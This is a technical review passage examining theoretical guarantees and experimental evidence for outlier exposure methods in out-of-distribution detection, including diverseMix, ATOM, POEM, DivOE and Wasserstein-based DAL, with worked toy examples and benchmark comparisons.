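### Outliers in every direction

In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) argue for diverse surrogates using a model in which the developer doesn't know the direction of the test outliers from the ID data. ID inputs follow a narrow Gaussian distribution around the origin, and test outliers follow an equally narrow one around a point a at distance α. If the surrogates form a single Gaussian around a point a′, also at distance α, the best classifier for the training data has a flat boundary halfway between the origin and a′. In the worst case, a is opposite a′ and the classifier misses every test outlier, which gives an error of 50% when ID inputs and outliers are equally common. If the surrogates instead surround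 the origin evenly on a sphere of radius α, the best boundary is a sphere of radius α/2, and the worst-case error is 0%.

T4 in the toy example is the one-dimensional version of this failure. But the perfect score depends on having infinitely many groups of surrogates. With finitely many very narrow groups, the best classifier flags a point if it is closer to the centre of some group than to the origin, which on the sphere means within 60 degrees of a group. In two dimensions, one group protects a third of all directions. In 100 dimensions, it protects about one in 20 million, so protecting every direction would take at least that many groups.

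The model still predicts more protection than coverage alone would, because each group protects a wide cone and not just the small region where its samples fall. This protection comes from the assumed Gaussian shape, which determines the best classifier even where there are almost no data. A neural network need not extrapolate the same way.

### Making new groups by mixing

Collecting more kinds of outliers is expensive, so Yao and colleagues propose generating them from existing ones. Their method, diverseMix, is a variant of mixup, a common data augmentation technique. It takes two surrogate outliers x and x′ and trains on the weighted average wx + (1 − w)x′. Ordinary mixup chooses w independently of the inputs, whereas diverseMix bases it on the detector's current scores for x and x′, so the weight for a given pair can change during training.

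Theorem 3 applies the ordering of Theorem 2 to the mixed set. It assumes that mixtures have semantics that the original outliers lack, so that mixing adds groups. This seems reasonable for a blend of a chair and a mountain, which is neither. But the added groups reduce the shift error only if test outliers occur in them, and few deployed systems will receive overlaid photographs.

Mixtures also always lie between the originals. In the toy example, averages of points on [2, 3] stay on [2, 3], so they add no coverage of T2, T3 or T4. They weaken the coverage of T1 if the developer trains only on equal-weight averages, which are common near 2.5 and rare near 2. With a surrogate miss rate of 1%, the highest possible miss rate for T1 rises from 2% to 14%. Mixing works better if the originals lie on both sides of the missing region. Surrogates on [2, 3] and [5, 6] would produce some mixtures on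 [3, 4], where T3 lies.

The same property becomes a problem when the ID data lie between groups of outliers. If the surrogates lie on [−2, −1] and [2, 3], the equal-weight average of one point from each group always falls on [0, 1], where the ID data are. If the groups are equally common, half of all random pairs take one point from each group, and the resulting mixtures are as dense as the ID inputs at the centre of the ID range. With ten ID classes and an outlier penalty of weight 0.5, the classifier that minimizes the training loss gives the correct class a probability of only 0.70 at that centre, even though the class is certain. The developer has to accept more false alarms or lower the threshold, which lets in more outliers.

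The pixel average of two photographs rarely looks like a natural photograph of a third object. It is harder to tell whether it resembles one in the network's features. Other methods deliberately target the region near the ID data. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes MixOE as averaging an ID image with an outlier rather than two outliers.

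There is some evidence that training near the ID data can do harm. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out of distribution Detection*, Xiong (2025) reports that newer versions of several standard image classifiers are more accurate on ID data but detect outliers poorly, and attributes this mainly to mixup and label smoothing. Mixup there combined ID images with each other, so the result is only indirectly relevant to diverseMix. Unmixed surrogates can also reduce accuracy on inputs that resemble the ID data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, outlier exposure with TIN-597 lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of the familiar classes.

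### The evidence for diversity

With CIFAR-100 as ID data, diverseMix had an average FPR95 of 8.51%, compared with 19.54% for outlier exposure and 15.14% for POEM, a method that selects surrogate outliers close to the boundary of the ID data. Yao and colleagues' training procedure without mixing averaged 16.30%, which is the fairer baseline for judging the effect of mixing. Mixing thus accounts for about 8 of the 11 percentage points by which diverseMix beat outlier exposure.

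The comparison between mixing and simpler ways of altering the surrogate images is less clear, because Yao and colleagues report two FPR95 values for random colour changes. One table gives 24.36%, well above the unmixed baseline, and another gives 14.47%, below it. Some surrogate images also belonged to CIFAR classes, so the penalty discouraged confident predictions on a few objects from those classes.

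Yao and colleagues also report superior performance on both near and far outliers with ImageNet-200 as ID data. This is a harder test because plain outlier exposure had barely helped on that benchmark. No independent group seems to have replicated the diverseMix results.

Yao and colleagues tested diversity more directly in an ablation. Reducing the number of surrogate images hurt detection only a little, while reducing the number of classes hurt it a lot. This is evidence that a developer with a limited budget gains more from adding a class than from adding another thousand images of the same class. The result also fits the general form of the bound, in which more samples from the same distribution cannot reduce the shift.

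The ablation is much weaker evidence for the theorem's explanation. If the test outliers belong to none of the surrogate classes, as a sound benchmark requires, then the surrogates cover none of them, whether the developer uses a hundred classes or a thousand. For a rich hypothesis class, the shift error is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain why the larger number works better. A more likely explanation is that a network trained on many classes learns features that also separate unfamiliar outliers from ID data. Lau and colleagues' results for anomaly detection, where a handful of synthetic points helped far more than coverage could explain, suggest something similar. Removing classes may also remove the ones that most resemble the ID data or the test outliers, in which case the ablation partly measures the effect of closeness.

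A sharper test would compare adding one group of surrogate outliers that matches the test outliers with adding many groups that do not. For a rich class, only the matching group lowers the shift error. If the unrelated groups help nearly as much, the benefit must come from how the network generalizes. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) provides a benchmark that could support part of this test. It takes the training outliers from a different group than the test outliers and lets researchers vary the size of the training pool, but they would have to vary the number of distinct kinds separately.

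A surrogate set with many classes does not guarantee good detection. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as surrogates, and plain outlier exposure still had an average FPR95 of 69.17%. The paper's method, RecOE, lowered this to 63.57%, although AUROC fell from 85.78% to 80.78%. The paper concludes that RecOE does not depend solely on a diverse surrogate set. But both methods used the same 800 surrogate classes, so the comparison cannot show how much worse either would perform with fewer.

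## Surrogate outliers close to the in-distribution data

A developer can look for surrogates that lie just outside the ID data instead of collecting as many kinds of outliers as possible. The idea is that a detector only has to learn where the ID data end. If it draws this boundary correctly, it will also flag everything farther away, so the surrogates need not include far outliers.

This argument holds only if the hypothesis class is restricted so that a detector's decisions next to the ID data determine its decisions farther out. Otherwise, a detector could flag a thin layer around the ID data and accept everything beyond it.

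### When the boundary decides the rest

The premise holds for detectors with a star-shaped acceptance region G. This means that there is a centre c among the ID data such that, if the detector accepts a point, it also accepts the whole straight line from c to that point. Suppose the surrogates lie on a sphere around c and all test outliers lie on or beyond it. Move each test outlier straight towards c until it reaches the sphere, and let T′ be the distribution of the resulting points. If the detector accepts an outlier, it also accepts the corresponding point on the sphere, so

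T(G) ≤ T′(G) ≤ B · A(G),

where B is the largest ratio of the density of T′ to that of A. The surrogates therefore have to cover the directions of the test outliers but not their distances.

In high dimensions, this alone helps very little. If the surrogates are uniform on a sphere in 100 dimensions and all test outliers lie within 60 degrees of one direction, B is at least about 20 million. A useful guarantee requires a more restricted class or surrogates in the same directions as the test outliers, which a diverse set could help provide.

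In the toy example with ID data on [0, 1], suppose the surrogates are either uniform on [1, 1.2] or split equally between [−0.2, 0] and [1, 1.2]. The table gives the possible test miss rates of detectors that make no errors on the training distribution.

| Detectors accept | T1, T2 and T3, surrogates on the right | T4, surrogates on the right | T1, T2 and T3, surrogates on both sides | T4, surrogates on both sides |
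|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to a threshold | 0 | 1 | No detector fits | No detector fits |
| One interval | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A union of two intervals | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

A threshold detector that flags surrogates just to the right of 1 also flags T1, T2 and T3, although the surrogates cover none of them. These surrogates don't help with T4, which is on the other side of the ID data. A detector that accepts two intervals can choose [0, 1] and [2, 4], which makes no training errors but misses all of T1, T2 and T3. Any detector that flags all the original surrogates on [2, 3] is guaranteed to catch T1, but this guarantee is lost when the surrogates are moved inwards.

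Surrogates close to the ID data help the detector catch test outliers that are also close to it. If test outliers are uniform on [1.2, 1.7], the original detector, which flags everything above 1.5, misses 60% of them. Surrogates on [1, 1.2] lower the threshold to 1, and the detector then catches all the test outliers.

### The Gaussian model of ATOM

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, prove a guarantee for a class in which the boundary decides everything else. Their model has four parts:

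- **ID data** follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with mean μ and variance σ² in each direction. In high dimensions, most samples lie at a distance of about σ√d from μ.
- **Test outliers** can follow any distribution that puts at most a small share p of its probability within σ√d + σγ of μ. The number γ is the margin between ID data and outliers, in units of σ.
- **Detectors** accept everything inside a ball and flag everything outside it.
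- **Surrogates** are a mixture. A share ν is informative and lies on a sphere around μ, somewhat outside the ID data, with a density at least η times that of the uniform distribution on the sphere. Another share ν consists of ID inputs that have slipped in. The rest are easy outliers, most of them very far away.

The easy outliers are a problem because good and bad detectors both flag them, while the stray ID inputs can favour a bad detector. Chen and colleagues therefore select surrogates before using them, a step they call outlier mining:

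1. Average the ID samples to get a provisional centre, and compute the radius of the ball from their distances to it.
2. Keep only the surrogates whose distance from the provisional centre lies in an interval [a, b]. With suitable limits, this keeps the informative surrogates and removes nearly all the others.
3. Search near the provisional centre for the point with the fewest kept surrogates within a distance t, which is slightly less than the radius of the sphere. Use this point as the final centre.

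The theorem assumes n ≥ (Cd/γ⁴) · ln(1/δ) ID samples and m ≥ exp(Cγ⁴)/(ν²η²) · ln(dσ/δ) surrogates, where C is a sufficiently large constant, along with some conditions on the distances. Then, for suitable values of a, b and t, with probability at least 1 − δ, the detector has a false alarm rate of at most exp(−cγ²), where c is another constant, and a test miss rate of at most p. The full version also allows an adversary to alter each outlier slightly.

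The bound on the miss rate holds for every test distribution in the model, on any side of the ID data, and contains no shift term. The assumptions about balls and distant outliers already remove the shift without the surrogates. Chen and colleagues also show that the average of the ID samples alone gives a detector with the same guarantee if n is of order d/γ², so the surrogates only reduce the number of ID samples needed.

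### What the saving costs

Without surrogates, the estimate of μ from the ID samples must be accurate to within about σγ. With surrogates, accuracy to within about σγ² is enough, because step 3 refines the estimate. The error of the average is about σ√(d/n), so the required n falls from order d/γ² to order d/γ⁴. If γ grows as d^(1/8), the required n falls from order d^(3/4) to order √d. For the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image, this is a drop from about 413 to 55, ignoring constants and logarithms.

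The required number of surrogates contains the factor exp(Cγ⁴), which becomes exp(C√d) for the same γ. Even with C = 1, this factor is about 10²⁴ in 3,072 dimensions. Saving about 360 ID images would therefore require more surrogate images than anyone could collect.

This factor comes from step 3. To reject a wrong centre, the developer needs a surrogate unusually close to it. Such surrogates lie in a cap whose share of the sphere shrinks exponentially in γ⁴. For the factor to grow only polynomially with d, γ⁴ can grow no faster than log d, so the number of ID samples needed would fall by at most a factor of order √(log d).

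Chen and colleagues avoid the exponential factor by assuming that the informative surrogates are exactly uniform on the sphere. The developer can then use the average of the kept surrogates as the centre, and needs only about d/(γ²ν²) of them, up to a logarithmic factor. The average works because the surrogates surround μ evenly. If a real collection had more images on one side, the average would move towards that side.

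### How POEM selects boundary outliers

Ming, Fan and Li (2022), in *POEM*, select surrogates with a model of the boundary that they update during training. A linear function f of the network's features estimates the log-odds that an input is an outlier. The boundary score of an input is −|f|, which is highest where the model is least certain. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw the weights of f at random from their posterior distribution, which describes how uncertain the current estimate is.
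2. Compute the boundary scores of a random pool of 400,000 surrogates, and select the 50,000 with the highest scores.
3. Train the network on the ID data and the selected surrogates.
4. Update the posterior using the network's new features.

The method draws the weights at random, a technique known as Thompson sampling, so it tries different plausible boundaries instead of relying on its current best guess. On CIFAR-100, POEM had an average FPR95 of 15.14%, compared with 19.25% for the same loss with randomly chosen surrogates. Training with three times as many random surrogates lowered the 19.25% only to 19.19%.

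POEM's advantage was smaller when Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned already trained networks in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*. On CIFAR-100, POEM reached 26.50%, against 27.86% for random selection with the same loss. With ImageNet as the in-distribution data, it did slightly worse than random selection.

POEM's theorem assumes that the ID and surrogate features follow Gaussians with equal variance σ², centred at μ and −μ respectively. The detectors have flat boundaries through the origin, and the trained detector takes its direction from the sum of the ID samples minus the sum of the surrogates. If the selected surrogates have an average |f| of at most ε, the theorem gives an upper bound on the miss rate, and this bound falls as ε falls.

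This does not show that boundary outliers are better than random ones. Let σ = 1, let μ be 3 units from the origin, and take 100 samples of each kind with 900 features. Reducing ε from 1 to 0 lowers the bound from about 35% to 33%, but direct calculation gives an actual miss rate of about 0.7% with random surrogates and 4.2% with surrogates on the boundary. The boundary surrogates do worse because they halve the component of the detector's direction along μ without reducing the noise in other directions. A classifier that adjusts its boundary to individual errors might still benefit from them, but the theorem does not cover that case.

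The theorem also bounds misses only for the surrogate distribution. In an appendix, Ming and colleagues sketch why a similar result should hold for test outliers whose centre differs from −μ by at most a quarter of the length of μ. Such outliers are on the same side of the ID data as the surrogates, so the extension would not help with a case like T4.

### Extrapolating towards the ID data

Selection works only if the pool contains outliers near the boundary. Zhu and colleagues drop this assumption because developers rarely know which inputs lie near the boundary and may not be able to collect them. Their method, DivOE, alters half of the existing surrogates in each batch by taking five gradient steps that increase the outlier exposure loss. This makes the altered outliers harder for the current network to distinguish from ID inputs. DivOE limits the total change to each outlier, whereas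 training with a Wasserstein ball limits the average change across outliers.

The limit also determines how much DivOE can achieve. In the toy example, if surrogates on [2, 3] can move by at most 0.05, they reach only 1.95, far from the ID boundary at 1. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the original outliers must not be too far from the ID data.

Their theorem reuses POEM's Gaussian model and bound. They assume that extrapolation lowers the limit on the average |f| by some amount, and conclude that the bound on the miss rate falls. The theorem therefore assumes the benefit of extrapolation, and it inherits the other limitations of POEM's analysis.

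DivOE lowered FPR95 from 27.67% with plain outlier exposure to 24.80% on CIFAR-100, and from 13.76% to 11.66% on CIFAR-10. When Zhu and colleagues extrapolated every surrogate instead of half of them, FPR95 rose to 43.18% on CIFAR-100 and 22.05% on CIFAR-10, much worse than with no extrapolation. Training evidently still required the original outliers. Replacing them should have done little harm if a correct boundary were enough, although the altered images may also differ from natural outliers near the boundary.

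### Do near surrogates help with far outliers?

Training on near outliers may not help with far ones, because neural networks need not satisfy the boundary premise. Experiments with ATOM and POEM, which mine the surrogate data for harder outliers, partly address this concern. Mining still helped when the test outliers were street numbers, textures and scenes, which are mostly far from the CIFAR classes. On CIFAR-100, it lowered ATOM's average FPR95 on unaltered outliers from 51.50% to 32.30%, with adversarial training in both cases.

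*GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) goes further and argues that outlier exposure is "boundary calibration, not OOD coverage". Abrahao divided the TIN-597 surrogates by how closely their features pointed towards the mean of a CIFAR-10 class, and trained a network on each group. The table gives results on near outliers.

| Surrogates used | Number | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.03% | 48.18% |
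| Cosine similarity 0.5 to 0.7 | 1,289 | 88.82% | 38.83% |
| Cosine similarity 0.7 to 0.85 | 15,526 | 93.99% | 23.96% |
| Cosine similarity above 0.85 | 13,035 | 94.45% | 20.36% |
| All | 29,850 | 94.14% | 19.65% |

The most ID-like surrogates performed nearly as well as the full set. But the least ID-like group was also about a tenth the size of the others, and Abrahao notes that the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of similarity from that of sample size. The test outliers were near ones, so the results do not show what happens with far outliers.

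Abrahao found that the surrogates and the near test outliers had almost the same average feature length and similarity to the class means, as one would expect if the surrogates covered the test outliers in feature space. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, AUROC on Tiny ImageNet fell from 99.92% to 95.20% when he replaced the TIN-597 surrogates with photographs of scenes. Some of the original performance therefore probably came from the resemblance between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet, which both consist of ImageNet pictures.

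*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* provides a more direct test. It trains on near outliers, which come from the same kind of sensor or signal as the ID data, and tests on far outliers, which come from other kinds. Adding the near outliers lowered FPR95 from 2.12% to 1.90% on a collection of single-channel series, but raised it from 3.30% to 4.21% on a multichannel collection. Training on far outliers improved detection of near ones on both collections. The pool of near outliers was much smaller, which may explain part of the difference. The training also used a contrastive loss instead of the usual uniform target.

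Results for synthetic outliers are mixed as well. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports the best far-outlier results in its comparison, but the competing methods differed in more than their outliers. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), which focuses on near outliers, calls its method "competitive rather than dominant" on far ones. Near surrogates can help with far outliers, but the experiments do not support relying on them alone.

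### False alarms

Surrogates that are too close can overlap the ID data. Suppose the toy surrogates are uniform on [0.9, 1.1]. If errors on ID data and surrogates count equally, the best threshold is 0.9, which flags 10% of ID inputs. If the developer limits false alarms to 5%, the threshold rises to 0.95 and the detector misses a quarter of the surrogates. It still catches T1, T2 and T3, so the limit causes misses only among outliers next to the ID data.

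In a neural network, training on surrogates close to the ID data can also worsen detection of other outliers. Chen and colleagues varied how many of the hardest surrogates they skipped before selecting a quarter of the pool. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and Tiny Images as surrogates, FPR95 was 44.38% when they skipped none, 26.91% when they skipped the hardest eighth of the pool, and 38.56% when they skipped three quarters. They attribute the poor result from skipping none to surrogates that closely resemble the ID data. Skipping none worked best when the surrogates were randomly cropped ImageNet images, far fewer of which resembled the ID data.

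However, near surrogates do not always harm the classifier. In Abrahao's comparison, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.41% with only the most ID-like surrogates, 94.24% with all of them, and 95.22% without outlier exposure. Developers therefore want surrogates close to the ID data but have to remove those that belong to it, and an automatic score cannot always tell the two apart.

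## Wasserstein distance and worst-case training

Coverage gives no protection against a test outlier just outside the surrogate range, although most detectors would treat it much like nearby surrogates. A bound based on the Wasserstein distance uses this similarity. It assumes that the detector's loss changes only gradually between neighbouring inputs, so a low loss on the surrogates implies a fairly low loss nearby. The bound can therefore apply to test outliers in regions with no surrogates, as long as they are not too far away.

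### The cost of moving probability

The Wasserstein-1 distance W(A, T) is the least average distance over which we must move the probability of A to turn it into T. A plan for doing this pairs test outliers x with surrogates x′, and W(A, T) is the average distance within a pair under the best plan:

W(A, T) = inf over all pairings of T with A of E ‖x − x′‖.

On a line, the best plan keeps the points in order. In the toy example, it moves every point by 1 to turn the surrogates, uniform on [2, 3], into T3, uniform on [3, 4].

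Now let ℓ(x) be the detector's loss if x is an outlier, such as the penalty in outlier exposure. Suppose ℓ is L-Lipschitz, which means that ℓ(x) and ℓ(x′) never differ by more than L‖x − x′‖. Then

average loss under T ≤ average loss under A + L · W(A, T).

The proof pairs test outliers with surrogates according to the best transport plan. The loss on each test outlier is at most the loss on its surrogate partner plus L times the distance between them, and averaging over all pairs gives the bound. Wang and colleagues use this bound for the shift term in their analysis of outlier exposure. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, W(A, T) is also the largest difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's averages under the two distributions. It is therefore a kind of discrepancy, taken over all 1-Lipschitz functions instead of the detectors in a hypothesis class.

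The 0–1 loss jumps at the threshold, so the toy example needs a smoother loss. Let the loss be 1 up to x = 1, fall linearly to 0 at x = 2, and stay at 0 after that. Then L is 1, and the average loss on the surrogates is 0.

| Test outliers | Distance from A | Bound on average loss | Actual average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, on [2, 2.5] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| T2, on [2.5, 3.5] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
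| T3, on [3, 4] | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| T4, on [−2, −1] | 4 | 4 | 1 |

A detector that accepts everything up to 1 has a loss of 1 on every outlier it misses, so its miss rate is at most the average loss. The original detector, with its threshold at 1.5, has a smaller margin. Any outlier it misses is at least 0.5 away from every surrogate, so its miss rate is at most twice the Wasserstein distance. This bound is 50% for T1 and vacuous for T2.

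Neither T3 nor T4 overlaps A, so total variation is 1 for both, but the Wasserstein distance is four times as large for T4 as for T3. If all surrogates were at 2 and all test outliers at 2.01, the Wasserstein distance would be 0.01, but no finite density ratio would exist.

However, the distance does not depend on direction. Outliers uniform on [1, 2] are as far from A as T3 is, but their average loss is 0.5 instead of 0.

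The bound cannot help when the test outliers are at least as far from the surrogates as the ID data are. The inequality holds for any distribution in place of T, including the ID distribution, so in this case the bound is at least as high as the average outlier loss on ID data. A useful detector accepts nearly all ID data, so this loss is close to its maximum. In the toy example, the ID data are at distance 2 from A, so the bound cannot help with T4.

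Surrogates next to the ID data have the same problem. If they are uniform on [1, 1.2], their Wasserstein distance is 0.6 from the ID data but 1.15 from T1, and even larger from T2 and T3. A threshold detector trained on them detects all three, but the Wasserstein bound is vacuous for each.

### What smoothness costs in a deep network

If every layer of a network is Lipschitz, the product of the layers' constants is a valid L. With 40 layers that can each double a distance, this product is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. The smallest valid L may be far lower, but it cannot be small if slight changes to an image can fool the network.

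Suppose a change of length 0.5 can raise the loss from 0 to 1, so L is at least 2. Suppose also that the colour values of test outliers, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by 0.1 on average from those of their surrogate partners. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, so the distance is at least 5.5 and the shift term is at least 11.

A useful guarantee needs a far smaller shift term. In the earlier ten-class example, every missed outlier has a loss at least 0.368 above the minimum, so to guarantee a miss rate of at most 20%, the average excess loss on the surrogates plus L · W(A, T) must be at most 0.074.

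Wang and colleagues defend the smoothness assumption by pointing to networks with bounded weights and inputs. But their remark concerns how the loss changes with the weights, which matters for the sampling error. The shift term depends on how the loss changes with the input, and they give no value for the constant that bounds this change.

L is much easier to control if we measure distances between the features in the network's last hidden layer, because only one linear layer and the softmax come after them. If the distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all features (the ℓ1 norm), L is at most the largest difference between two classes' weights on any one feature, which the developer can compute from the network's weights. The remaining difficulty is W(A, T), which now depends on the features the network has learned as well as on the unknown T.

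### Training against a ball of distributions

Wang and colleagues try to reduce the shift term with Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning (DAL). DAL minimizes the ID loss plus the highest average outlier loss over all distributions within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the surrogates, a set known as a Wasserstein ball. They chose this ball over one based on an f-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because an f-divergence ball around a finite sample contains only reweighted versions of that sample and so adds no new outliers.

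Their main guarantee, Theorem 3, concerns the trained model's ID loss plus its average loss on outliers from T. If ID data and outliers have equal weight, then with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−t) this risk is at most the sum of

- the worst-case risk, which is the lowest value of the ID loss plus the highest outlier loss in the ball that any model in the class achieves;
- the remaining shift, L · max(W(A, T) − ρ, 0);
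- a sampling error, which grows with t and, under further smoothness conditions, shrinks like 1/√n and 1/√m.

The proof runs as follows.

1. Training minimizes the worst-case objective on the samples. Up to the sampling error, the trained model also comes close to minimizing it on the full distributions.
2. If W(A, T) is at most ρ, then T is in the ball, and the average loss on T cannot exceed the highest in the ball.
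3. If W(A, T) is larger than ρ, mix T and A so that T has the share ρ/W(A, T). The mixture is at distance ρ from A, so it is in the ball. It is at distance W(A, T) − ρ from T, so replacing it with T raises the average loss by at most L times that distance.

For T3 and ρ = 0.5, for example, the mixture is uniform on [2, 4].

The version of the theorem with explicit rates has a sampling error proportional to the square root of the number of weights. With a million weights and 50,000 ID images, the square root of their ratio is about 4.5 before any constants, so the theorem gives no usable number for a network of this size. It is useful for showing how the other two parts depend on ρ.

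### The trade-off in the radius

The worst distribution in the ball moves surrogates onto the ID data. In the toy example, the cheapest way to reach a loss of 1 is to move a surrogate to x = 1, the edge of the ID range. A surrogate at 2 has to travel a distance of 1, and one at 3 a distance of 2, so the nearest ones move first. Moving the nearest share q costs q + q²/2 on average. Setting this equal to ρ gives a worst-case outlier loss of

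q = √(1 + 2ρ) − 1,

which holds up to ρ = 1.5, when all the surrogates have reached the edge. Adding the remaining shift gives the bounds in the table. The ID loss is zero here, and we ignore the sampling error.

| Test outliers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.5 | Actual average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1 | 0 |
| T2 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1 | 0 |
| T3 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 1 | 0 |
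| T4 | 4 | 3.91 | 3.73 | 3.5 | 1 |

The bound for T3 improves from a vacuous 1 to 0.73, which is still far above the actual loss of 0. The bound for T4 never becomes informative.

The best radius is always the distance W(A, T). For each unit increase in ρ, the highest loss in the ball rises by at most L, while the term for the remaining shift falls by exactly L until it reaches zero. Beyond that point, increasing ρ can only raise the bound. A developer who does not know the distance can easily choose too large a radius. For example, ρ = 1 is right for T3 but nearly triples the bound for T1.

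Better training cannot lower the worst-case miss rate below √(1 + 2ρ) − 1 for any detector that accepts all the ID data, because the worst distribution has outliers where the ID data are. Changing the loss between 1 and 2 does not change this bound. At ρ = 2 the ball contains the ID distribution, and no detector can accept ID data and reject outliers with the same distribution.

Training can move the threshold. With ρ = 0.5, the worst-case miss rate is 62% at the original threshold of 1.5 and 41% at a threshold of 1. Any positive radius favours the lower threshold, so worst-case training has much the same effect here as choosing surrogates close to the ID data.

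Worst-case training fails on T4 even if the hypothesis class contains two-sided detectors and the radius is very large. The worst-case distribution need not place outliers to the left of the ID data, because the right-hand edge is closer and the loss there is already at its maximum. Training on that distribution therefore does not penalize the detector for missing outliers on the left.

### How DAL finds the worst case

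Searching over all distributions in a ball looks impossible, but a duality theorem reduces it to a separate search for each surrogate. For m surrogates x₁, …, xₘ, the highest average loss in the ball equals

inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + (1/m) Σᵢ sup over x′ of [ ℓ(x′) − γ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ] }.

γ is the penalty per unit of distance. Each surrogate moves to the point where the loss minus the penalty for the distance moved is highest. In the toy example with ρ = 0.5, the right value of γ is about 0.71. A surrogate at 2.2 would incur a penalty of 0.85 to reach a loss of 1, so it moves. For a surrogate at 2.6, the penalty would be 1.13, which is more than the loss it would reach, so it stays.

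Each training step of DAL on CIFAR works like this:

1. Draw 128 ID images and 256 surrogates, and compute the surrogates' features in the last hidden layer.
2. Add a little random noise to each surrogate's features, then take ten gradient steps that increase its outlier loss minus γ times the size of the change.
3. Lower γ if the average change is smaller than ρ and raise it if the change is larger, keeping γ between 0 and a fixed maximum.
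4. Update the network using the ID images and the changed surrogate features.

The procedure departs from the theorem in several ways. The guarantee requires the highest loss in the ball, which ten gradient steps may not find. The changed features may not correspond to any image. The features also change as the network learns, so the ball differs from one training step to the next. A network could double all its features and halve the weights of its last layer, which would leave its predictions unchanged but make a ball of fixed radius half as large relative to the features. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies only in the feature space and that the ball may not include the real outliers.

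The choice of ρ is also a problem. It was selected from 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 using validation data set aside from the ID data and the surrogates. But outliers drawn from A are at distance zero from A, so the best choice for them under the theorem is ρ = 0. Validation on surrogates can show that a radius is too large for training to succeed, but it provides no information about the distance to T.

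### DAL's results

DAL's average FPR95 over five test sets was well below OE's on CIFAR-100 and somewhat below it on CIFAR-10. The main comparison trained DAL for 50 passes over the data and OE for 10, so the middle column of the next table is the fairer baseline.

| ID data | OE, 10 passes | OE, 50 passes | DAL, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.67% | 3.07% | 2.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.14% | 37.35% | 29.68% |

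Longer training thus accounts for about 6 of the 13 percentage points on CIFAR-100, and for most of the gain on CIFAR-10. The rest seems to come from the search. When Wang and colleagues replaced the ten gradient steps with random noise, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 36.47%, close to that of OE with equal training. It was 34.12% with one gradient step and 30.38% with ten.

The gain on CIFAR-100 varied a lot between test sets. On street numbers, FPR95 fell from 46.73% to 19.35%, while on LSUN, a collection of scenes, it fell only from 16.30% to 16.05%. The theorem suggests that such differences should depend on each test set's distance from the surrogates, but the paper doesn't report these distances. They would be hard to estimate, because the error of a Wasserstein distance estimated from m samples in d dimensions can shrink as slowly as m^(−1/d). With 20 features, halving the error could take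 about a million times as many samples.

One experiment comes closer to the theorem's assumptions by fixing the features and training only the last layer, so the Wasserstein ball stays the same throughout training. In this experiment, DAL lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 50.09% to 43.37%, about half the improvement in the main comparison. Much of DAL's benefit therefore seems to depend on changing the features, which the theorem does not describe.

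The sweep over ρ only weakly supports the predicted trade-off. The table shows FPR95 on CIFAR-10 for two values of the maximum penalty γ, with the other settings unchanged.

| Maximum γ | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 10 | ρ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.91% | 2.98% | 2.56% | 2.58% | 95.48% |
| 50 | 2.79% | 2.68% | 2.84% | 2.71% | 96.48% |

The theorem correctly predicts that a very large radius is harmful. At ρ = 100 the detector was no better than guessing, which is expected if the changed surrogates had moved into the region of the ID data. The theorem also predicts gradual improvement as the radius increases up to the true distance, but the radius hardly mattered between 0.01 and 10. One possible reason is that ρ only acts through slow adjustments to γ, so the surrogates may have changed more or less than the radius allows. On CIFAR-100, training with larger gradient steps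 also failed at ρ = 100, but not at ρ = 0.5.

Results on ImageNet were less impressive. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, DAL had an average FPR95 of 46.57%, behind POEM at 44.93%. DAL's advantage over OE is unclear because of an apparent misprint. The paper gives OE's average as 52.60%, which is also its value for one of the four test sets, but the four printed values average 47.93%. With ASH, a more advanced score, DAL reached 31.71%.

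### Changing the weights instead: DOE and W-DOE

DOE, which Qizhou Wang and others published in 2023 before DAL, also trains on worst-case outliers, but it changes the network's weights instead of the surrogates. For example, in a single layer that multiplies its input by a weight, raising the weight by 10% has the same effect as raising the input by 10%. Training a network with altered weights therefore amounts to training it on altered outliers. DOE limits how much the weights change, but not how far the implied outliers move from the surrogates. Its theory covers only the convergence of training and gives no guarantee for outliers from T.

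*W-DOE* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) added a Wasserstein constraint and proved that changing the weights throughout a network changes the distribution of the implied inputs. The proof requires every layer's weight matrix to have a non-zero determinant, and so to be square. This cannot hold for every layer of a network that turns thousands of pixel values into ten class scores. Also, a distribution that differs from A is not necessarily closer to T.

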